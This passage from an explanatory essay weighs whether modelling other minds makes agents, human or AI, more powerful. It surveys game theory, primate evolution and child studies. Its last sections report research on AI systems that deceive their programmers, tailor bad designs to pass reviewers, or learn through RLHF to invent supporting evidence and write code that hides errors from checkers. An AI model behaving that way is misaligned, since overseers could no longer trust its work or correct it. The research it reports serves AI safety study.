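Her constant changes of strategy make her hard to predict, although she isn't trying to be.

Theory of mind also helped less when the opponent was less predictable. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, two moves beat any given move. An opponent with a learning speed of 1 considers both equally good and picks one at random, so even a first-order agent that models the opponent correctly guesses wrong half the time. Second-order agents that learned slowly lost to first-order agents in this game.

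The same pattern appeared outside games of pure conflict. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found that first-order theory of mind helped simulated traders make better trades. Second-order theory of mind helped further because traders could allow for offers their competitors might make, and higher orders again seemed to add less.

### Learning what others want when the game keeps changing

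De Weerd's players faced the same game repeatedly, which favours memory. Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, asked what happens when new situations keep arriving. In the simplest version of their model, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then chooses between two outcomes on that side. Each player knows her own payoff from every outcome but not the other player's. Each game draws its four outcomes at random from a pool that gains new outcomes over time. The players come from large populations in which strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common.

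Naive players learn each situation separately, and in a new one they can rely only on their own payoffs. Sophisticated players assume that the second mover picks what she prefers, and they remember which outcomes she chose over others. Robalino and Robson call this a "theory of preferences" and treat it as one aspect of theory of mind.

Suppose the second mover will choose between the first mover's best and worst outcomes if she goes left, and between her two middle outcomes if she goes right. She should go left if the second mover prefers her best outcome to her worst, and right otherwise. If the second mover's preferences are independent of hers, she can't infer them from her own payoffs, so any naive rule is wrong in half of these games. A sophisticated player can choose correctly if she has seen the second mover choose between those same best and worst outcomes once, in any earlier game.

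As the pool of outcomes grows, the number of possible games grows far faster than the number of the other player's preferences to learn. A pool of N outcomes has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, each with one preference to learn, but N⁴ possible games. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs and 10,000 games, while twenty give 190 pairs and 160,000 games.

The gain from modelling other players depends on how quickly new outcomes arrive. In the model, with N outcomes in the pool, players play about N^α games before the next one is added, so a higher α gives them more time to learn. Each new outcome adds about N pairs of outcomes, and sophisticated players can keep up with these if α is above 1. Players have played at most about N^(α+1) games in total. If α is below 3, this becomes a vanishing share of the N⁴ possible games, and naive players face almost only new games. Robalino and Robson proved that when α is between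 1 and 3, the sophisticated players who make the best use of what they learn eventually make up the whole population of first movers. The range is wider if players have more than two actions at each turn. With three actions, it runs from 1 to 8.

The advantage can disappear outside this range. If α is below 1, too much is new for any player to cope with. If α is above the upper limit, naive players in at least one role have seen most of their situations before and may do just as well. A small added penalty for sophistication doesn't change the result inside the range, but could give naive players the advantage outside it. Robalino and Robson add that naive players may carry the greater burden when memory takes many resources, because they have to remember whole games. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* makes a similar point: one sophisticated strategy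 that works across many interactions can take fewer resources than many simple ones.

People seem to learn as the model describes. In 2014, Robalino, Robson and Erik Kimbrough ran a simplified version of it as an experiment. The participants learned their opponents' preferences over time but did not learn complete games.

In the storeroom, the guard's preferences still apply in new situations that the object-only system's records do not cover. An object-only system could in principle fill in a table of which options he chooses over others, and Robalino and Robson stress that their sophisticated players need not literally think anything. But a system that used such a table to predict his choices in new situations would have a working model of his desires, so it would no longer be object-only.

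The theorem also relies on second movers choosing according to their own preferences. They cannot gain by choosing otherwise to mislead future opponents, because each match brings together random members of large populations. If the same two players expect to meet again, however, the second mover might gain by misleading her opponent.

### How deception raises the order

When players do have a reason to mislead each other, each may need to reason at a higher order than the other. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a deceiver as reasoning one order above the target. To catch the deceiver, the target has to model how the deceiver is modelling her, which gives the deceiver a reason to go higher still. The paper traces the idea to Stefan Sarkadi, who published a simulation in 2023 of an arms race in which deception drives agents to develop higher orders of theory of mind.

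In the storeroom, a guard who believes a forged letter loses the drum. If he asks himself why the visitor wants him to believe it, he will ring his manager. A visitor who anticipates this will choose a night when the manager is on a plane. Each step defeats the one before it, and none requires new knowledge of locks or chemicals.

This logic sets no upper limit on the order of reasoning, but people seem to stop early. Saad and colleagues cite behavioural models in which people mostly reason at the first or second order. Their data come from Avalon, a game in which two "Evil" players hide among three "Good" ones and secretly sabotage the group's missions. The investigator in their data considers what every other player believes. If a player is already under strong suspicion, the investigator also considers what that player wants the investigator to believe, and why. Second-order reasoning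 about everyone would take more work and often find nothing.

De Weerd's results suggest that a deceiver reasoning at the fourth or fifth order would gain little over one who stopped at the third. But his players had only a few moves and could not speak. A conversation offers far more ways to plant a belief, so reasoning beyond the third order could be more useful there.

### Extortion by a fixed rule

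A player can also exploit another without modelling him. The clearest example is in Press and Dyson (2012), *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, which uses the standard payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

The extortioner, X, looks only at the previous round and then cooperates with a fixed probability. The probabilities are 11/13 if both cooperated, 1/2 if only she did, 7/26 if only her opponent Y did, and 0 if both defected. Whatever Y does, the long-run average scores s_X and s_Y then satisfy

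s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1)

The 1 in this equation is what each player gets when both always defect. X's gain above that level is always three times Y's.

Press and Dyson proved this with determinants, hence the name "zero-determinant strategies", but a table is enough to check it.

| Last round | X's chance of cooperating next | Change in X's cooperation | X's payoff minus 1 | Y's payoff minus 1 | X's gain minus three times Y's |
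|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column gives the change from X's last move to her chance of cooperating next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The last column is always 26 times the third. X's rate of cooperation must stay between 0 and 1, so over a long game these changes must average zero. The last column must then average zero too, as the equation states, whatever strategy Y uses.

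If Y always cooperates, X settles into cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11. Y then averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, per round, and X averages about 3.73. Two players who always cooperated would get 3 each.

#### Why an opponent who only adapts gives in

Suppose Y adjusts his play to raise his own score and pays no attention to X's. If he always defects, he gets 1 point a round. If he tosses a coin each time, he gets 1.52 and X gets 2.56. If he always cooperates, he gets 1.91, the most he can get against this rule. Each improvement in Y's score raises X's by three times as much, but Y has no reason to care.

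Press and Dyson simulated such a player, Y, against a harsher extortioner, X, who took five times Y's gain. They varied how easily Y could change each part of his strategy. In every run Y ended up cooperating fully, and scored 1.59 points a round against X's 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens, but they proved that a longer memory would not help Y, since for any strategy that uses a long history there is a short-memory strategy that gives X exactly the same score. Perfect records of every round would therefore not help an object-only system either.

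#### Why an opponent with a theory of mind can refuse

In Press and Dyson's account, Y has a theory of mind if he believes X has her own strategy and could change it in response to what he does. He can then treat the game as an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If he stops cooperating, both fall to 1 point a round. He loses 0.91 points a round but X loses 2.73, so he may hope she will offer better terms. The best terms he can expect are equal shares, which tit for tat provides.

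Y's refusal works only if X is paying attention. Press and Dyson imagine a case where she has set her rule and stopped watching. Refusing then hurts Y without getting her to change the rule, so his best choice is to cooperate.

X needs only four probabilities and a random number generator to carry out the extortion, so a system that models only physical objects could do it. Choosing the probabilities requires knowing what each outcome is worth to Y, but the rules of this game specify those values. Theory of mind becomes useful when X has to decide whether to leave the strategy running unattended. She can do so if Y only adapts, but if he can refuse, Press and Dyson advise her to stay, watch for signs of refusal and perhaps demand less.

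Extortion also does badly once it becomes common. If two players both use the rule above, each one's gain has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. They then get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that such strategies do not last in an evolving population. Extortioners could do better if they recognised one another, but the paper argues that this advantage would probably be short-lived because their opponents would evolve ways to defeat that recognition.

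### Random play, simple opponents and unheard threats

A player with no model of anyone can be safe in a game of pure conflict by playing at random. In all four of de Weerd's games, random play gives an expected score of zero against an opponent of any order. For example, if Limited Bidding has only three tokens, any contest still undecided after the first round is a version of matching pennies, where each player's best strategy is to toss a coin. Once both players know this, the first round becomes a version of rock-paper-scissors, where random play is also best. A machine can play at random more easily than a person can, because people are poor at producing random sequences.

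But a player who chooses at random can't win either. In the first international programming competition for rock-paper-scissors, held in 2000, random play earned only an average score. Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won by looking for patterns in its opponents' moves while allowing for opponents that did the same to it. Random play also fails as a defence outside games of pure conflict, as it did for the extortion victim who tossed a coin.

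Modelling a simple opponent's mind can make a player do worse. If a mismatcher shows heads every time out of habit, a matcher who remembers this can show heads and win every round. But if he assumes that she is thinking about him, he will reason that she expects heads and will switch to tails, so he will show tails and lose every round. De Weerd's agents guard against this mistake by starting with no confidence in theory of mind and trusting a higher order only when it predicts something that the lower orders got wrong. Even so, third-order agents in rock-paper-scissors did relatively poorly against opponents who never changed their move, whereas first-order agents beat such opponents almost every time. In further experiments by de Weerd and colleagues, remembering more of the opponent's past moves seemed to help more in rock-paper-scissors than modelling her mind did, but in Limited Bidding,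 theory of mind had benefits that memory alone did not.

Understanding others can also make a player easier to coerce. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that someone who cannot hear or comprehend a threat has an advantage over someone who can. A threat works only if the target receives it, understands it, believes the other party will carry it out, and believes giving in will prevent that. The object-only system cannot understand a threat. If the guard shouts that he will call the police unless it puts the drum down, the system registers only a noise. A guard who knows this has no reason to make the threat and must stop the system some other way.

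This is consistent with Press and Dyson, whose most easily exploited player has no theory of mind. Their extortioner never announces anything. The exploited player, Y, learns from the payoffs over repeated rounds, as an animal learns to avoid an electric fence. Ignorance therefore protects a system from threats that exist only as messages, including threats of something that could happen only once, but not from repeated punishment if the system can learn from experience. Ignorance also makes the system harder for others to deter.

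### When the gain is large, small or negative

Modelling other players helps most when they follow patterns or react to what they see, when new situations keep arising, and when they can't protect themselves by acting at random. The storeroom guard meets all three conditions. He has habits and preferences, a visitor can keep telling him new stories, and he can't decide whom to let in by tossing a coin, because that wouldn't protect the storeroom.

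Modelling other players helps little against someone who already reasons at the second order, in a familiar game where good records are enough, or in a game where the best play is known and works against everyone. If the guard has to call a control room and read out a code before he opens the door, whatever he believes about the visitor, modelling his beliefs is not enough to get the door open.

An agent does worse by modelling other players when it credits a dull opponent with plans he doesn't have, or when it understands a threat and so gives up something that a less perceptive agent would have kept.

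## Did modelling other minds make humans powerful?

Games with fixed rules and small prizes can show that modelling an opponent helps a player do better, but not that it brings power on a larger scale. Humans are the obvious case to examine, because they model minds better than any other species and are the only one to have built cities, vaccines or nuclear weapons. If their skill at modelling minds explains what they have built, theory of mind deserves much of the credit and the blame for what people can do to the world. Two leading explanations of human intelligence give theory of mind a central place, but they disagree about what our ancestors mostly used it for.

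### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

In the 1960s most researchers assumed that primates became clever by solving practical problems, such as finding food and getting it out of its shell. Alison Jolly, who was studying wild lemurs, noticed that lemurs were less skilled than monkeys with objects but had comparable social skills. This suggested that social skill had evolved before skill with objects. Nicholas Humphrey developed the idea in his 1976 essay "The social function of the intellect", and Frans de Waal's *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982) described the social manoeuvring among chimpanzees in an Arnhem colony. In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected the main papers in *Machiavellian Intelligence*.

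The hypothesis holds that competition within social groups selected for intelligence. Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, explain why it appeals to people who study human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size within a few million years, even though large brains use a lot of energy and make birth difficult, so some pressure must have kept favouring them. Social competition could have supplied that pressure because rivals become harder to fool as apes become cleverer, whereas fruit becomes no harder to find. Selection then keeps favouring whoever can reason one step further. De Weerd and his colleagues found small returns beyond the second order, which suggests that such a race would soon slow down unless shifting alliances reward deeper reasoning than two-player games do.

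Researchers have tested four predictions of the hypothesis:

- Species with more complicated social lives have larger brains, or at least a larger neocortex (the part of the brain most involved in learning, memory and processing information).
- Species with a larger neocortex deceive one another more.
- Humans differ from other apes more in social skills than in physical ones.
- People who become better at modelling minds use the ability to outwit others.

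### Brains, deception and fruit

Robin Dunbar tested the prediction about social life in 1992 by comparing 38 genera of primates. Those that lived in larger groups had a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, while the share of fruit in their diet made no difference. Researchers usually call this version the social brain hypothesis.

Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, studied tactical deception using field records that Byrne and Whiten had collected from expert primatologists. An act counted as tactical deception if an animal used some normal behaviour in a way that another animal was likely to misread, to the first animal's advantage. National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys* gives the sample as 18 species. Bush babies and lemurs deceived least, and macaques and great apes were among those that deceived most. After adjusting for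 how long people had watched each species, Byrne and Corp found that neocortex volume predicted the rate of deception well. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size did, which is a problem for treating group size as the measure of social difficulty.

An animal can deceive in this sense without theory of mind. It may only have learned that a certain behaviour gets it food, much as a fixed rule can extort points from an opponent. In a 2004 University of St Andrews release, *Monkeying around*, Byrne said that a deceiver has to learn quickly about many individuals, their relatives and their past quarrels, "and perhaps even what they know". An animal could learn most of this without attributing beliefs to anyone.

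The link between the neocortex and deception also weakened in McNally and Jackson's (2013) study of 24 species, *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*. They scored each species from 0 to 3 on whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps to raise others' young. More cooperative species deceived more, and once the analysis included cooperation, the relative size of the neocortex had no significant effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. McNally and Jackson think that deception depends on cooperation, because a liar gains nothing over an open cheat in a group where nobody helps anybody. They warn that almost all the records of deception are anecdotes.

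The most serious challenge to the social explanation came from DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They compared more than 140 species, controlling for body size and shared ancestry, and found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Several measures of social life, including group size, did not predict brain size. DeCasien's account, *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, suggests two reasons why fruit-eaters have larger brains. Fruit is scattered in time and space and often has a protective skin, so finding and eating it may take more thought. It also supplies more energy, which a large brain needs.

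DeCasien began the work after noticing that two earlier studies contradicted each other. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other found them in species where several males and several females live and mate together. Both were presented as support for the social brain hypothesis. A hypothesis that fits either result is hard to test, because it doesn't specify in advance which kind of social life is most demanding.

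Later work has not settled the matter. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) studied 128 species with a method that allows for the time a species takes to adapt to a new way of life. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size left after accounting for body size. More complex mating systems generally went with larger brains, but doubling group size predicted a brain about 3% smaller over the whole history of primates. Grabowski and colleagues also suggest that leaf-eaters have small brains because they spend their energy on large digestive systems. If so, the link between diet and brain size may reflect how much energy a species has for its brain more than what it needs to think about.

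The answer also depends on how researchers measure the brain. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social life correlated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet correlated with brain size relative to body size.

Two papers from July 2026 point in different directions on whether social life explains large brains. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* argues that primates' bodies grew first and their brains followed. In monkeys and apes, the brain kept growing past the size expected for the body, which the paper connects with costly social skills. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* points out that earlier research concentrated on animals that resemble humans, such as other mammals, or that are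 very social, such as birds. It tested the social explanation on the group that includes octopuses and squid, and found that ecological factors explained brain size instead. A large brain can therefore evolve without social competition, though this doesn't settle what happened among primates.

A more controlled comparison gave the opposite result. In *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025) compared two wild populations of one cichlid species. The populations live in similar ecological conditions, but differences in the supply of shelters make one more social than the other. The more social fish had larger brains.

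Brain size is a poor measure of theory of mind. Behavioural studies come closer to measuring it, but their results also conflict. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) tested 96 animals from six species and found the pattern the social hypothesis predicts, though six species is a small sample for a claim about species. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) reports that macaques with very different social styles were about equally good at modelling minds.

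### Two-year-olds and apes on the same tests

Tests can compare humans with apes directly, without relying on brain size. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could walk and talk but had not been to school. If humans differed from apes only in having more general intelligence, the children should have beaten the apes by similar margins on physical and social tasks.

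The physical tasks included following a reward as its hiding place moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, and reaching a reward with a stick. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution they had just seen, use a person's gestures to find a hidden reward, follow someone's gaze, and work out what a person was trying and failing to do. The table gives the share of correct responses.

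| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. In one physical task, reaching a reward with a stick, the chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and the children 23%.

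The results therefore supported the prediction that humans stand out socially, but the details don't favour the Machiavellian explanation. The overall social score is the average of three scales, and social learning accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees, while theory of mind accounts for about a fifth. The theory-of-mind tasks dealt with gaze and intentions, not false beliefs, and none of the 16 tasks required anyone to deceive or outwit a rival. Herrmann and colleagues took the results as support for a different idea, that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another.

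They also consider the possibility that humans are set apart by a general ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's mental states, rather than by a specifically social skill. The children did better than the apes on three of the four causality tasks, such as using a noise to find a hidden reward. If so, a system that modelled only objects but was very good at inferring hidden causes would share much of what made humans successful, and it might have most of what it needs to start modelling minds.

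One objection is that humans designed and ran the experiment, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues answer that earlier studies with these tasks found no sign that animals performed significantly differently with a human partner than with one of their own species. They add that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Dogs have gained food and shelter from their social skill but very little power, so social skill alone is not enough to make a species powerful.

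### Teaching honest children to lie

Comparisons between species can't establish that theory of mind causes deception, because species differ in so many other ways. Studies of children had the same weakness. Lying and theory of mind develop at around the same age, and even if one reliably developed first, that would not prove that it causes the other (South Carolina Public Radio, 2015).

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) recruited three-year-olds who did not yet lie in a hide-and-seek game, even though they could win a sticker by misleading an experimenter about where it was. They randomly assigned the children to learn about either mental states, including false beliefs, or physical concepts. The children who learned about mental states began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. Some children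 in the physical group also started to lie over the following days, but that group lied less often throughout.

This experiment comes closer than any other with people to comparing a mind-modelling agent with an object-only system. Both groups had the same reason to want the sticker, and only the lessons differed. The training didn't have to make the children greedier, because they already had a goal that a lie would serve. Ding and colleagues, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, argue that the children had not merely memorised their lessons, since they applied them to a new social problem weeks later.

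Theory of mind seems to affect lying less when it develops ordinarily than when it is taught. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four (*A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying*). Lying went on to develop more in children who understood that people want different things and may lack knowledge that others have, and in children with better self-control. Understanding false beliefs, the ability that Ding and colleagues had taught, made no difference. A partial theory of mind may therefore be enough for a child to start lying. *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites two meta-analyses, which found that children with better theory of mind lie only slightly more.

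Gao and colleagues also ran a training experiment with 66 children aged nine and ten who had told the truth about a disappointing present. Half spent four weekly sessions discussing stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffs and jokes, while the others discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks later, the children who had discussed minds were more likely to tell a polite lie about a present, but the effect had faded after six months. The same kind of knowledge thus led to selfish lies in one experiment and considerate ones in the other, depending on which kind the children had a reason to tell.

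### Learning from other people

According to the main rival to the Machiavellian hypothesis, humans became successful because each generation learned what earlier ones had worked out and added to it. Nobody could invent chemistry in one lifetime, but people can make poisons and locks because they build on what others discovered. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this process cumulative cultural evolution, and he and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich have both argued for this explanation.

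This process could also have driven runaway growth in intelligence. As Baimel and colleagues describe it, once a group had built up useful knowledge, selection favoured brains that were better at acquiring it and passing it on. Better learners then made that knowledge grow faster, which made learning still more valuable, so brains could keep growing even if people weren't trying to outwit each other.

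Modelling minds remains essential, but for learning, teaching and cooperating instead. Suppose a boy watches a toolmaker strike a stone, wipe her forehead, drop the stone by accident and strike it again at a steeper angle. To copy her efficiently, he has to work out which movements she intended and what each was for. If she wants to teach him, she has to notice what he doesn't know. If they hunt together, each needs to know what the other will do, and that the other knows the plan too. Tomasello calls this last ability shared intentionality. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* quotes his description of it as interactions in which participants "share psychological states with one another".

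This explanation fits the results from the apes. Two-and-a-half-year-old children were no better than chimpanzees at tasks involving space or quantities, but far better at learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this early social skill lets children later acquire mathematics and technology, and that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. But children's brains continue to mature after that age, so teaching may not account for all of the later gap between humans and chimpanzees.

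#### A game that pits copying against cunning

Baimel and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other with 280 children aged three to seven in Vancouver. In the game they used, a "proposer" divides four stickers between two baskets, a "responder" chooses one basket, and the proposer keeps the other. Each child first watched two adults play three rounds, then took over as proposer against the same responder.

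The adult proposer also did several pointless things, such as tapping each sticker twice and shuffling the stickers around. The demonstrations differed in how the adults played:

- In one version, a box hid the stickers and the choice, so the child learned nothing about how either adult played.
- In another, the proposer split the stickers evenly. This revealed nothing about the responder's preferences, so a strategist should play as if the box had been there, but a copier should split evenly.
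- In a third, the proposer put three stickers in one basket and one in the other, and the responder kindly took the single sticker. Copying and strategy both favour an uneven split here.
- A fourth version had a selfish responder. Against someone who always takes the fuller basket, a proposer keeps two stickers by splitting evenly but only one by splitting three to one.

The children mostly copied what they had seen, and kept doing so over four rounds even though this sometimes earned them fewer stickers. Those who were better at modelling minds copied fewer of the pointless actions, as the cultural explanation predicts. But these children were no better at using what they knew about the responder to win stickers.

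This counts against the idea that children try trickery first, though the experiment's design may have biased the result. The adults' game looked like a lesson in how to play, and even a child who was good at strategy might sensibly copy a lesson. Baimel and colleagues accept that people both copy and strategise, but argue that they have to learn the local rules before they can exploit them. The children in Ding's experiment also learned to lie from a lesson.

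#### Objections to the cultural explanation

Tomasello's critics think he exaggerates the gap between humans and other apes. De Saint-Laurent (2015), in *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, argues that he understates the social skills of other apes. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* argues that the great benefits humans now get from cooperation can't explain why the desire to cooperate evolved in our ancestors but not in those of chimpanzees, because natural selection doesn't favor traits for their future benefits.

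Researchers also disagree about how much theory of mind a learner needs. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) contrasts the view that people learn from others by working out what a speaker believes and means with an account known as natural pedagogy, in which infants give priority to whatever an adult presents with a direct gaze and a special tone of voice. An infant could respond to these signals without representing anyone's beliefs, so a good deal of culture might pass between people before either has to model the other's mind in any depth.

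The Machiavellian and cultural explanations are rivals, but they may describe different stages of one process. Cooperation creates opportunities for deception, as McNally and Jackson argued, and learning from others provides much of the knowledge that makes a deceiver dangerous. The explanations still differ on where human power comes from. A Machiavellian ape gains at its neighbours' expense, which changes the group's hierarchy without giving the group any new ability. A group that teaches and coordinates can do things that none of its members could do before. On present evidence, the cultural explanation accounts better for cities and weapons, though theory of mind clearly also helps people deceive one another.

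### What carries over to an AI

The account of brain evolution applies least to AI. Primates that failed to win allies had fewer descendants, but an AI system needs neither allies nor a place in a group to survive. If social competition did make our ancestors cunning, that is no reason to expect cunning in a system with a different history. That difference is not very reassuring, though. The three-year-olds in Ding's experiment lied because they had a goal, an opportunity and a new understanding of what another person could be led to believe, and a machine could have all three without ever having competed with rivals.

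According to the cultural explanation, people had to model other minds to build up and pass on knowledge of the physical world, so their social skill came before their technical power. An AI that learns from text can take in the chemistry of many generations without having watched a teacher's hands or gaze. Theory of mind could therefore have been necessary for humans to become powerful and still be unnecessary for an AI that models only physical objects, provided that it can learn the chemistry without also learning about the people who wrote it down.

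Some researchers expect social skills to help machines as they help children. *The SocialAI school* draws on Tomasello's theory in a framework for artificial agents that could take part in a culture, and stresses that early social abilities in humans support later non-social ones. Social skills may matter less for a system that can learn from large amounts of text than for one that has to learn by taking part.

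Coordination is harder to replace with reading. A large dam or a weapons programme takes thousands of people, who have to understand what the others are doing and have a reason to cooperate. An AI that depends on people to supply its electricity, build its machines or carry out its plans would need the same cooperation, whether gained honestly or by manipulation. The less it depended on human labour, the less this source of human power would matter to it.

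## Why might an AI that models people be harder to keep safe?

An AI system that can predict what the people checking it will notice can choose what to show them. Some researchers have therefore proposed building systems that understand the physical world well but know little about people. They worry that if a system has bad goals, its ability to model people can make the results worse and harder to notice, though they don't claim that this ability causes the bad goals.

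### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described one such system on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety. He uses "genie" for an AI that carries out the tasks people give it. A behaviorist genie is prevented from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name refers to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. The genie could still have a crude model of people, so it might know slightly more about the guard than the object-only system does.

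Arbital lists four dangers that seem to depend on a detailed model of some mind, whether human or artificial:

- The AI's models of people might be detailed enough to suffer, which would make running them a moral wrong ("mindcrime").
- The AI might deceive or manipulate its programmers.
- The AI might redesign itself to be more capable, which is easier for a system that understands how minds like its own work.
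- The AI might imagine a hostile superintelligence elsewhere in the universe in so much detail that the imagined mind starts to influence it.

Yudkowsky liked the idea because one restriction would reduce all four dangers, and an AI that was extremely good with matter and technology could still change the course of history. He knew of few other restrictions that would make an AI safer without making it useless. But the genie's designers would still have to solve most of the problem of getting an AI to do as they intend and accept correction, and they would lose its help in working out what people value. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said the idea might matter one day but could wait until researchers "run out of urgent things to think about".

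### Reviewers who can't tell good work from bad

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI made a fuller case for caution in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). A human model is any part of an AI system that represents how people think, judge, prefer or react. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from how they judge whether they are getting it, such as by approving a proposal after a quick look. In their view, human models capture only how people judge, so a system that works hard to satisfy such a model may drift away from what people want. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone aims at it.

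Suppose an AI has to design the transit system for a new city. Its makers are not sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on invented cities. The designs look reasonable and are supported by figures and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust them more if the AI had no model of people. Such an AI would know about transit but nothing about its reviewers, so if a design looked good, the most likely reason would be that it was good. An AI that models people could also have made the design look good by appealing to what reviewers like.

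Suppose the AI produces 1,000 designs, of which 10% are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Half of the designs they pass are bad. If the AI shapes its bad designs to suit the reviewers, and they pass 90% of those too, the bad share of the designs they pass rises to 90%.

| | Designs | Passed when the AI knows nothing about the reviewers | Passed when bad designs are shaped to pass |
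|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Bad | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Share that are good | 10% | 50% | 10% |

In the first case, half the designs that pass are good, and adding a second reviewer who makes independent mistakes would raise this to 90%. In the second case, a design that passes is no more likely to be good than one picked at random, and adding reviewers doesn't help if the AI knows them all equally well. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the AI looks for designs that reviewers will approve, in a field where good-looking bad designs are easier to produce than good ones.

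Kumar and Garrabrant compare the AI to a student preparing for an exam. If she studies the subject, her score is a fairly good measure of how much she knows. If she studies past papers instead, her score measures how good she is at passing exams, and the higher it gets, the less it reflects her knowledge.

Leaving out human models would not completely remove the problem. When reviewers reject a design, engineers change the AI and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions that get past the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that uses a human model, partly because it acts less often. Engineers might go through a few dozen versions, whereas the main experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) trained language models on two million short passages, with a learned model of human preferences scoring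 the results.

Those experiments also produced a mild case of a model adapting to its reviewers. Paid reviewers compared summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, and the model learned from their choices. It ended up copying whole sentences from the original 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Reviewers preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 84% of cases for news and 96% for Reddit. The researchers concluded that the reviewers had not been judging the quality they wanted the model to learn. Reviewers could work faster by mostly checking whether sentences had been copied. The copying did little damage because copied sentences are usually true. In a check of 30 summaries of each kind, 29 news summaries and 26 Reddit summaries were accurate.

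Wen, Zhong and colleagues found a more harmful case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce whatever a stand-in for human reviewers scores highly. Their models were small even for 2024. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People judged the models' work on 250 questions of each kind, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

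| Task and source of the training scores | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model of general chat preferences | Up 9.4 points | From 40.8% to 48.2% | From 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, scored by a model of people judging such answers | Up 6.0 points | From 42.9% to 58.5% | From 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, scored by two simple tests | Up 14.3 points | From 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

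The training barely changed how often the models were right. In the second row, the reviewers did worse than chance. The question-answering models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

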